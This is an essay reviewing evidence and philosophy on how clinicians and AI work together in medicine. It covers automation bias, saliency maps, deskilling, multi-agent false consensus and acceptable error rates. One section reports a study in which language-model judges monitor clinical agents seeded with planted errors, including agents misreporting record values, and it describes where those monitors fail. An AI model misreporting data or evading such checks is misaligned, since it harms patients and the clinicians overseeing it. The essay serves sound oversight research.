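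Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge each case before seeing the model's answer, or at the same time as the model. Two findings count against requiring clinicians to go first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found across 52 clinical studies that clinicians who saw the case and the AI output together did better than those who judged the case first.

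These findings are compatible with automation bias. Suppose that seeing the model's answer first raises a doctor's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the answer is right and lowers it by 40 points when it is wrong. Seeing the answer first then improves the doctor's average accuracy as long as the model is wrong in fewer than 20% of cases. But more of the remaining mistakes will be ones the model introduced, and there will be no independent judgement to compare with the model's answer. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy to have doctors judge cases independently first, especially for diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

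### Results pooled across studies

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies that compared people working with and without language models. Only two had accuracy results that could be combined. Together they suggested that people with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the result is almost uninformative.

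Two other studies scored diagnosis and management together. People with a model scored 4.88 percentage points higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 9.12. The prediction interval, which estimates the effect in a new setting, ran from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, a person using the model didn't always do better than the model alone. Models improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%.

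A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), found more favourable results. It covered 140 studies of many kinds of AI, and 121 of them (86%) reported positive results. These could be gains in accuracy, but also faster work or users liking the system. Most of the studies measured short-term performance on a task. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four measured outcomes for patients in real care.

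The favourable average and the results of the trials with planted errors can both be true, because following a model that is usually right raises a doctor's overall accuracy even if the doctor rarely notices its mistakes.

### Whether explanations help users reject wrong answers

An explanation could help a doctor catch a mistake even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer. A radiologist told that a scan shows fluid around the heart, for example, can check the scan. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

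| Type of output | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the model when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed the model's wrong answers about equally often whether it reasoned step by step or gave a single diagnosis. This comparison does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases instead of 75%), which explains part of the gain from that format. Among cases where the model's output was equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

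The list of five seems to have been harmful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so readers stop considering other possibilities. But the model did not fail on the same cases in every format, and a radiologist can reach the same wrong diagnosis without deferring to the model. The effect of the format may therefore be smaller than the gap between 80% and 30%.

Results for saliency maps are mixed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with maps than with the AI's output alone. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding maps raised it to 88.5%, which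 was not a significant further improvement. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that whether the AI was correct and clinicians' prior attitudes to it had more consistent effects than explanations did.

A direct warning may work better than an explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average accuracy rating from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial didn't test the two signals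 separately. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors that all the models tend to make.

### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on AI for years may become worse at catching its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They looked only at examinations that doctors performed *without* AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

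Getting used to AI is a plausible explanation, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may have contributed. It also compared periods of only a few months, so it cannot show whether the decline lasts. If it does, short trials will overestimate how well clinicians can check a model after years of use. Most of the studies Strong and colleagues reviewed were too short to detect this.

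### Models that check other models

A second model never tires and can check every action, but it makes mistakes of its own. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six downloadable language models as judges of AI agents that look up results and order treatment in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs, mostly by real agents, and made 416 faulty copies with one planted error each, such as a tenfold overdose or an order for the wrong patient. The main measure was

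discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged.

The judges were scored on discrimination, so a judge could not score well by flagging everything. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, their discrimination was about zero, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the record system's responses, discrimination rose to 0.75 and false alarms fell to 6%. The reasoning did not help, and including it made the judges worse at noticing when an agent had misreported a value from the record.

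When errors are rare, even a good judge raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 10,000 runs contain an error. A judge that catches 85 of them and wrongly flags about 2.6% of the correct runs raises 85 real warnings and about 255 false ones, so only a quarter of its warnings are real. Ghafouri reports the same share for the strongest judge at an error rate of 1%, and 63% at an error rate of 5%. A more cautious judge, gpt-oss 20B, flagged only about 1% of correct runs but missed 29% of the errors. By the same calculation, roughly 40% of its warnings would be real. If most warnings are false, a clinician who has to review every one may learn to dismiss them.

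More judges of the same kind added little. Combining all six raised discrimination only from 0.81, the best single score, to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. A program that applied fixed rules to the full record was more useful as a partner, although it caught fewer errors on its own:

| Planted error | Cases | Caught by the rules | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
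| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| All eight types | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the planted errors, but the study cannot show how many false alarms the combination would raise, because correct runs were included only if they passed the same rules. The planted errors were also simpler than many real ones. The newest commercial models might be better judges, but MedGemma 27B, a specialised medical model, was not. It missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

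### False agreement among AI agents

Some systems have several AI agents discuss a case, like specialists at a hospital meeting. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six such systems on 14,400 test cases, using another AI model to look for failures in the discussions. In 98.42% of cases, agents at some point repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. In 28.76%, the final answer gave undue weight to an agent's assigned role, for instance by preferring the opinion of an agent assigned to be a senior specialist. In 5.11%, a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view.

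The 98.42% figure overstates the problem, because repeating an initial view is harmless when the view is right. The rates are also approximate, since medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 failures they checked from those the auditing model had identified. But many of the systems were less accurate than a single model when that model was already strong, which is a separate reason to doubt them. Agreement among such agents is weak evidence that an answer is right, because they often share the same underlying model and read one another's opinions before deciding. The scurvy case diagnosed by MAI-DxO suggests that a panel can still help if its design forces it to look for contrary evidence.

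### What separates the successes from the failures

The more successful checkers had access to the evidence. The radiologists in MASAI read the mammograms, and Ghafouri's judges became useful once they could compare an agent's claims with the patient's record. Judges given only a final answer had little to check it against, and the agents in Zhu and colleagues' study often went back to one another's opinions instead of the case. Access alone is not enough, since Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists could see the mammograms and still followed wrong suggestions.

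Checking also worked better when the checker and the system failed on different cases. Adding fixed rules to a group of language models helped more than adding further language models. For the same reason, pairing a model with a clinician should help, provided the clinician's judgement stays independent.

Successful workflows also directed people's attention to particular cases. In MASAI, a second radiologist still read the mammograms that the AI rated as riskier, and the traffic lights showed physicians which recommendations to doubt. General training in AI did not have this effect in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. When a clinician and a model disagree, Amoei and colleagues advise sending the case to a second clinician who judges it independently, instead of having either defer to the other. This takes staff time, so it is practical only if disagreements are fairly rare.

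These comparisons are between studies with different tasks and users, so they can't establish how much each feature contributes. A workflow that succeeds at first may also deteriorate. Amoei and colleagues point out that an updated model can become more accurate on average while failing more often on the cases that clinicians also get wrong, and that clinicians may gradually learn to defer to the model. A hospital that tracked only the model's accuracy would see an improvement after such an update and no change as clinicians became more deferential.

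## Whether a low error rate justifies trust

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called on hospitals to stop training radiologists. As Wachter recounts in *Premature Autopsy*, Hinton thought it obvious that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. In *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?*, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado (2022) compares neural networks with pigeons to argue that even if deep learning did do better, that would not be a good enough reason to replace radiologists.

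### The pigeon experiment

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) taught pigeons to recognise breast cancer. Each bird worked in a box with a touchscreen and a food dispenser. It pecked at a microscope image of breast tissue, then at a blue or yellow button, one meaning "cancer" and the other "benign". A correct choice earned a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the same image came back until the bird got it right.

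Over 15 days, the birds' accuracy on 24 images rose from chance (50%) to 85%. They did almost as well on images they had never seen (85%) as on familiar ones (87%), so they had learned something general about how cancer looks. In another test, four birds had individual AUCs between 0.73 and 0.85, and their summed votes had an AUC of 0.99. However, the birds had already trained on all 48 images in that test, so the 0.99 is weak evidence of how well a flock would do on new patients.

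Mammograms were harder for the birds. When they had to detect tiny calcium deposits, they were right about 84% of the familiar images and 72% of the new ones. They also had to tell cancerous masses from harmless ones. After 80 days of training, the two best birds averaged about 80% on the training images, but on new images the group scored 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four, because the birds had memorised the training images. This was the only task they failed, yet the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, an article about Alvarado's work, begins with the claim that pigeons can quickly learn to detect cancerous masses on X-rays.

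### Alvarado's argument

Alvarado's argument has five steps:

1. People who want to replace radiologists point out that deep networks are more accurate, cheaper and better at prediction.
2. If all this were true of pigeons, it would not be a sufficient reason to trust pigeons in the way these people want to trust networks.
3. It is therefore not a sufficient reason to trust networks in that way either.
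4. In any case, nobody has established that deep networks are as reliable as a medical device should be, and there are fundamental obstacles to doing so.
5. There is therefore no good reason to replace radiologists with deep networks.

Step 2 rests on an intuition, and real pigeons are a poor test of it because they failed at classifying masses and saw only a few dozen images. A fairer test is to imagine a flock that had outperformed radiologists in a trial with 100,000 women. Some reluctance would probably remain, because a bird can't explain its choice, discuss the result with a patient or take responsibility for it. But many people might accept the flock's verdict as a test result, much as miners once treated a canary's collapse as a warning of gas. The intuition is therefore a good reason not to give pigeons a radiologist's job, but a weaker reason not to use their output. Alvarado seems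 to accept this difference. The University of Oregon's *New ‘Understood’ video looks at how humans should use AI* reports Alvarado's view that AI can sometimes be a helpful tool but should not replace people.

Step 4 was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now, because AI-supported screening has since kept the rate of interval cancers within the limit set in advance in the MASAI trial. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial is evidence about radiologists and AI working together. The evidence for AI alone comes mainly from stored images, such as the UK mammograms on which Google's system caught more cancers than the first human reader. One system's success also doesn't mean others will work, as the failures of Epic's sepsis model showed.

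Step 4 is now too strong as a claim about all deep networks, because researchers can establish reliability for one system and one use at a time. Random sampling of patients makes it possible to estimate a system's average error rate even if, as Symons and Horner argued, its software is too complex to test. Results from one hospital may not hold at another, but that is a reason to do more testing, not to give up on it. Alvarado's conclusion about replacement still has some support, since nobody has tested a screening programme without radiologists as thoroughly as MASAI tested one with them. A simpler reason to keep radiologists is that they could find some of the cases that even a more accurate machine would miss, as an expert quoted by Smithsonian Magazine expects.

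### Computational reliabilism

Other philosophers think that reliability can justify belief without insight into how a system works. They build on reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this theory, someone with good eyesight who sees a cup on a table is justified in believing it is there, even without knowing how eyes work.

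Durán and Formanek adapted this theory to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and called the result computational reliabilism. They illustrate it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, which is less likely if the machine is unreliable and made today's good cup by luck.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that its recommended dose is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation. They doubt that explanation tools could provide this justification. A heat map or a simplified model is the output of another program, so doctors would need a reason to trust that program as well. This problem is less serious than they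 suggest, because researchers can test whether a heat map is faithful by erasing parts of the image. But such a test supports their wider point, since it justifies trust in the map by checking how well the map performs.

Nobody can observe reliability directly, so Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of it from Durán and Formanek:

- *Verification and validation.* Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with real data.
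- *Robustness analysis.* They check whether a result reflects something real or depends on a questionable simplification in the model.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Methods that have worked well before count in a program's favour, and methods that have failed count against it.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists judge the design and the results.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, as an example of software without such support. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent an overdose when the software failed.

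#### Why accuracy is only one indicator

Durán doesn't think that high accuracy is enough to justify believing a model's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. (Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time, but AUC measures only how well the network ranks criminals above other people.) Durán argues that however accurate the network is, it gives no justification for believing that someone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, not on the shape of a face.

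The example is less decisive than it looks. If the network had predicted convictions equally well in random samples of the public, its output would be some evidence, even if nobody could explain the connection. The stronger objection is that Wu and Zhang did not test it on such a sample. About 39% of their photographs showed people who were wanted or convicted, far more than in most populations. Where criminals are rare, most of the people the network flagged would be innocent.

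Reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, as successful in the United States, although other writers have said that many of the claims made for it were exaggerated. In Denmark and South Korea, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The local doctors may have been wrong, but such a large difference should make a hospital cautious about relying on results from elsewhere.

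#### From belief to action

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable program justifies treatment. Suppose a program correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups believe the prediction and want to put safety first. What they should do depends on how they and the parents weigh the risk of sepsis against the risk of side effects, and they can't work that out from the program's error rate.

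In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues accept much of this but doubt that belief and action are so easy to separate. A program that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in judgements about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. If the program is opaque, the patient and the doctor can't find those judgements or disagree with them. Véliz and colleagues also warn that people tend to trust algorithms too much, and suggest that being able to retrace a recommendation might offer some protection. The evidence for that is mixed, as the studies of explanations and automation bias showed.

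Véliz and colleagues' most practical objection is that a reliable program can become unreliable. They imagine a program that has learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the program may start to overestimate how serious these patients' cancers are, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery. This would be hard to notice, because a patient who has recovered from an unnecessary operation looks the same as one whose life it saved. They conclude that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. A trial would provide the most convincing evidence, but one that ended before the factory closed would have missed the problem, so the hospital would also need to keep monitoring the program.

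#### The reply to the critics

In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reply that their critics have mistaken computational reliabilism for a fixed checklist. The list of indicators is open, so a hospital could add, for example, a measure of the uncertainty in each of a model's outputs. The indicators' order of importance can vary, and together they support different degrees of trust. Durán and Jongsma also want doctors to understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. They agree that it is still an open question how much weight doctors should give to opaque programs.

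This reply makes the theory more flexible but less useful for making decisions. Two hospitals could agree on every indicator for the same model and still disagree on whether to use it. Durán later acknowledges that conflicts between indicators, and the weight each deserves, remain unresolved. The definition of reliability also requires a program to be right only "most of the time". A program that was right for 60% of patients would qualify, so a hospital still needs to decide how low the error rate must be, and for which patients. The reply also leaves the role of transparency unclear, because it presents computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency, but Véliz and colleagues noticed that the original article at one point calls transparency necessary.

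Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, extend the theory to clinicians who work with AI. They add an indicator called complementarity, which a team achieves when

team's error < the smaller of the clinician's error and the model's error.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model alone scored slightly higher than the physicians who used it, so the teams did not achieve complementarity on average. Ferrario and colleagues caution against using complementarity as the only standard. A team that is wrong 38% of the time would meet it if the clinician alone were wrong 40% of the time and the model alone 45%. Complementarity also does not measure the time and effort the improvement takes, and an overall gain can hide a loss for some groups of patients. They therefore treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence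 that a team is reliable, to be weighed with others.

### Strange errors

A theory based on how often a process is right gives every error the same weight. The philosopher Paul Humphreys thought this was a mistake. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, retell his story of Roger, who looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. Roger is almost always right, but very occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that such a mistake, however rare, would undermine our confidence in Roger's other judgements about cubes.

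Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if the answer would seem radically wrong to people who knew the truth. In the best-known example, researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda, and a neural network then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors can also happen by accident. A model that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases might diagnose meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of some pattern in the scan that nobody can identify.

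#### The oncologist and the model

Suppose an oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a model in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. The model has the lower error rate, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that this necessarily makes its answer better justified, because the nature and size of the errors matter as well as their number. We can usually ignore the nature and size of doctors' errors, since we make similar mistakes ourselves and know roughly what to expect, but we have no such background knowledge about a model.

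The arithmetic still strongly favours the model. Suppose both judged the same 1,000 patients and were both wrong about j of them. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The model is then right in 50 − j of the disagreements and the oncologist in 10 − j, so

share of disagreements in which the model is right = (50 − j) / (60 − 2j).

Since j can't be more than 10, this share is at least 83%. Someone with no other information about the patient would therefore be right at least that often to side with the model, however strange its mistakes were. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also say it is unclear whether a yes-or-no answer can be radically wrong, which makes eligibility for chemotherapy an awkward example for their argument.

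Their argument is stronger when there is other information about the case or the model. If the scan has an unusual artefact, or the patient differs from those in the test, the average over past disagreements may not apply. A strange error can also be evidence of how a model works. If an invisible change to a scan makes a model mistake an obvious tumour for an infection, the model was probably not relying on the tumour in the way a radiologist would. Its 99% accuracy might then depend on features of the test hospital's scans that are absent elsewhere.

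Some philosophers describe a similar worry using the distinction between justified belief and knowledge. According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), justification requires that errors be unlikely overall, but on a popular account knowledge also requires that each judgement be "safe", meaning that the answer would still be true in similar situations where the model gave the same answer. A model that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it fails this condition even when it is right, because it would give the same answer for a patient whose lung had re-expanded but who still had the drain. Pritchard argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that generative AI is unsafe in this sense, so trusting it does not lead to knowledge. A patient might reasonably care more about a low error rate than about whether the doctor knows the diagnosis in this sense. But unsafe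 answers are a practical problem when the patient population changes, because a clue that used to accompany the disease may no longer do so.

#### Capping strangeness

Humphreys suggested that a model should count as reliable only if its errors are never too strange. Researchers would first measure how similar people judge different answers to be. An elephant would be close to a hippopotamus, for example, and a cube far from both. They would then choose a maximum distance, δ, and accept a model only if no possible input could produce an answer further than δ from the correct one. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider turning this into a rule about which medical models hospitals may use.

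They find two difficulties with requiring that a model never make a strange error. First, nobody could be certain that a model meets the rule, because testers can only try a limited number of inputs. If 1,000 random cases produce no strange error, the rate of such errors is probably below 0.3%, but the rule requires it to be zero. Second, the rule could exclude a very accurate model that occasionally makes a strange error, in favour of a less accurate one that never does. More patients might then be harmed, though by more familiar kinds of error.

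Durán responds to Humphreys with conditions intended to prevent rare but serious errors, so that a theory based on reliability can still hold despite them. But errors are hard to prevent when nobody can predict what they will look like. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about generative scientific models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GenCast, which forecasts the weather. Their developers use established theory to guide training and confidence scores to screen out likely errors, which bounds a risk that would otherwise be unmanageable. The paper limits this conclusion to fields with mature theories. Much of diagnosis has no theory precise enough to rule out wrong answers this way.

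#### Whether weighting errors by harm is enough

Weighting errors by harm, as in decision curve analysis, answers much of Humphreys's objection without a separate measure of strangeness. Suppose an ordinary mistake counts as 1, and two of the model's ten mistakes are strange and count as 25 each. The model's total harm per 1,000 patients is then 8 + 50 = 58, and the oncologist's is 50. The oncologist would be the safer choice despite making five times as many mistakes.

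The calculation works only if the hospital knows how often the worst errors happen and how harmful they are. If it found no strange errors in 1,000 cases, there could still be three per 1,000 once the model is in use. At a weight of 25, these would add 75 to the model's total, which is more than the total for all the oncologist's mistakes. Doctors also make rare and terrible mistakes that a sample of 1,000 could miss, but experience gives some idea of what those are.

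A strange error is also not necessarily a harmful one. A radiologist would immediately dismiss a report that described a tumour as a hippopotamus, whereas an ordinary error, such as mistaking a tumour for a harmless cyst, might go unnoticed for a year. A hospital therefore has little reason to penalise strangeness for its own sake, though it has good reason to treat a strange error as a warning that the model may fail in ways its tests did not cover.

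### The error rates that staff accept

A radiology department in Copenhagen had to decide how many mistakes to tolerate when its new AI program, which graded knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, misclassified the first patient. The program sorted patients without immediate supervision, though a specialist later read every image. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how sceptical the team became, even though it had spent almost a year preparing and had tested the program on local patients.

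At a meeting in February 2022, the researchers asked radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators what error rate they would accept from human readers of these X-rays, and then what rate they would accept from AI. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI, a statistically significant difference.

The survey was small and informal. The question about humans always came first, which may have influenced the answers about AI. The researchers excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including this person would raise the averages to about 11.7% and 8.4%, and narrow the gap from 4.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The staff were also unusually familiar with AI, so other departments might answer differently.

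In an earlier test, the program made errors on 13% of X-rays, nearly twice the rate that the staff using it accepted from AI. Human readers had error rates of 10% to 14% on a similar task, so some of them would also have exceeded the limit for humans. Experts disagree about how to grade these X-rays, so part of each error rate may come from the reference standard.

Lenskjold et al. suggest that people forgive colleagues more easily because they know and like them, and that staff may fear AI's unknown errors or worry about being replaced. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. A survey also can't show which error rate people *should* accept.

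### Arguments over a stricter standard for machines

One reason to set a stricter limit on a program's errors than on a doctor's is that every hospital that installs the program gets the same faults. This doesn't mean that the program harms more people on average, since a thousand doctors who each misdiagnose 1% of their patients make as many mistakes as one program that misdiagnoses 1% of all those patients. But a bad update could suddenly cause thousands of mistakes, so it makes sense to protect against that with a stricter limit and by introducing the program gradually.

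Accountability is another reason. A doctor who makes a serious mistake may have to explain it to the patient, face a regulator or stop practising. Software can't do any of these things. Lenskjold and colleagues add that most approved AI devices are locked, meaning they don't change with use, so they can't learn from a mistake as a doctor might. An advantage of locking is that the hospital knows it is still using the version it tested.

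Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI*, argues that we should have similar expectations of radiologists and AI, and a healthy mistrust of both. Mazurowski's reasons are that the goal of radiology is the most accurate reading, and that people accept doctors' explanations even though humans are poor at explaining how they decide.

The strongest objection to a stricter standard is that it can harm patients by rejecting a better tool. Suppose that human readers misclassify 11% of knee X-rays and a new program misclassifies 8%. Under the Copenhagen staff's average limits, the humans could continue but the program would be excluded. Excluding it would cause 300 additional mistakes for every 10,000 patients. The patients affected by these mistakes would be hard to identify, whereas everyone would notice a patient misclassified by the program.

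Lenskjold and colleagues go further and ask whether a slightly less accurate program might be acceptable if it relieved a shortage of radiologists. In their department, the program was meant to handle common, low-risk X-rays so that radiologists could spend more time on complicated scans. If that led radiologists to miss fewer cancers, a few more wrong grades for arthritic knees could be justified. This reasoning would be much harder to accept for a program that read the cancer scans.

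Many of the reasons for strictness support asking for stronger evidence rather than a lower error rate. If the new program had made 16 errors on 200 X-rays, its observed error rate would be 8%, but the 95% upper limit would be about 12%, so the test would not show that it was better than readers who are wrong 11% of the time. With 160 errors on 2,000 X-rays, the upper limit would be about 9%. A hospital could reasonably reject the program after the smaller test and accept it after the larger one, without holding it to a lower error rate than its staff. The hospital could also reasonably ask for more evidence about an unfamiliar program than about a familiar kind of doctor, as long as it measured its doctors' errors too instead of assuming they were low.

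### Relying on a device and trusting a person

Part of the disagreement comes from using "trust" for two different attitudes. People who rely on a device expect it to work, but they usually expect more of a person they trust. Rathkopf and Heinrichs give the example of lending somebody a car. The owner thinks the borrower will probably take care of it, but also presumes that the borrower wants to, and not only out of self-interest. Other philosophers describe trust as mutual, because being trusted makes a person more willing to trust in return, but neither account fits a program that grades X-rays.

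The philosopher Thi Nguyen has proposed an account of trust that does apply to objects, in which trusting something means no longer questioning it, as a climber stops thinking about the rope. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that this attitude would be dangerous for anyone who decides how to use or regulate medical AI, and they conclude that "trustworthy AI" is a poor goal. Patients could still trust the people and institutions that test and supervise a program without trusting the program itself, just as someone can trust a prison system without trusting a prisoner.

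This distinction helps explain the intuition about pigeons. People could rely on a well-tested flock without trusting it, because pigeons cannot give reasons, promise to be more careful or apologise. Alvarado is right that greater accuracy would not change this. But a hospital does not need to trust a blood test in this sense to use it, so a low error rate in a well-conducted evaluation can be enough to justify relying on a program for a specific task.

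Being able to answer for a mistake matters because it gives people a reason to be careful, gives patients a way to seek an explanation or compensation, and helps to prevent the next mistake. It doesn't in itself make a mistake less likely, and an apology doesn't undo the harm to the patient. When a hospital uses AI, people have to answer for the AI's mistakes. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can do this, since they already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose inner workings they don't fully understand.

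Strange errors make responsibility harder to assign. According to Rathkopf and Heinrichs, people are normally to blame for harm only if they knew about the risk or should have known. Developers who test a model carelessly are to blame for the ordinary errors they miss. But if nobody could have anticipated a particular strange error, there may be nobody to blame, especially when one company built the model and another adapted it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore recommend exploring ways to compensate patients without first establishing who is to blame, while still holding careless people liable. They also suggest that patients may need to hear about strange errors before agreeing to AI in their care.

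Alvarado sees a further harm that can occur even when a program is right. The University of Oregon article describes the case of Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner who was denied parole because of an algorithm's risk score, despite his record as a model of rehabilitation. Neither Rodriguez nor the parole board could find out which facts had produced the score, so they couldn't challenge it. Alvarado calls this an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people by treating what they know as worthless. A patient or doctor whose observations are ignored in favour of a program's score could have the same complaint. A lower error rate wouldn't address this complaint, but a right to a second opinion from a human might.

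### The comparison with drug testing

London's argument that doctors can use a well-tested model without understanding it, as they do with some drugs, depends on what "well-tested" means. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski argue that comparing models to drugs is useful because it suggests a research strategy for AI, just as comparing DNA to a code suggested ways to study how cells make proteins. They don't think the similarities between drugs and models prove that the same trials will work for both.

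The strategy starts from the idea that a drug becomes a treatment only when combined with information about the dose, the timing, the patients who should and shouldn't take it, and the results to expect. Jonathan Kimmelman and London call this combination an intervention ensemble. Researchers develop it gradually, varying its parts until they know where the drug helps and where it stops being useful.

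Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar package for AI, a "learning ensemble", with three parts:

| Part | Information it contains | Example for a mammography model |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of reliability | Intended users, equipment and input data | Which scanners made the images, and which women they came from |
| Performance | Measures of error and the reasons for choosing them | Sensitivity and specificity at the chosen cut-off |
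| Function | What the output is for | Whether the score decides who is recalled or only advises a radiologist |

They explain the last part with the example of an electric screwdriver. Its immediate function is to turn screws, but its owner's purpose may be to hang a painting, and it can turn screws perfectly without the painting being hung. Similarly, a model can predict deaths from pneumonia accurately and still be a bad guide to who needs intensive care.

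The package supports two kinds of reliability. Ensemble-reliability means that the system works under the conditions its developers specified. Use-reliability means that another hospital has enough information to judge whether its own conditions are similar. MASAI provides strong evidence of ensemble-reliability for one system used with Swedish women and radiologists. A hospital in another country would have to compare its patients, scanners and staff with those in the trial before expecting the same results.

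Such a comparison can prevent some failures. Eniolade's kidney-disease models were missing several inputs in Boston, and a description of the required inputs would have made the problem obvious. Other failures would be harder to foresee. When the program that outlined organs on CT scans failed on a new collection, the available data did not show why. A list of conditions helps only if it includes the ones that matter, and nobody may know which those are if the model is opaque.

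Trial results are harder to rely on for AI than for drugs. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works by the same mechanism every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A software update can also replace the product that the trial tested, and even a locked model may face new scanners or different patients. A drug's effects can vary between patients too, but its molecules stay the same after approval. AI that has passed a trial therefore has to be checked again after each update and whenever the conditions of use change.
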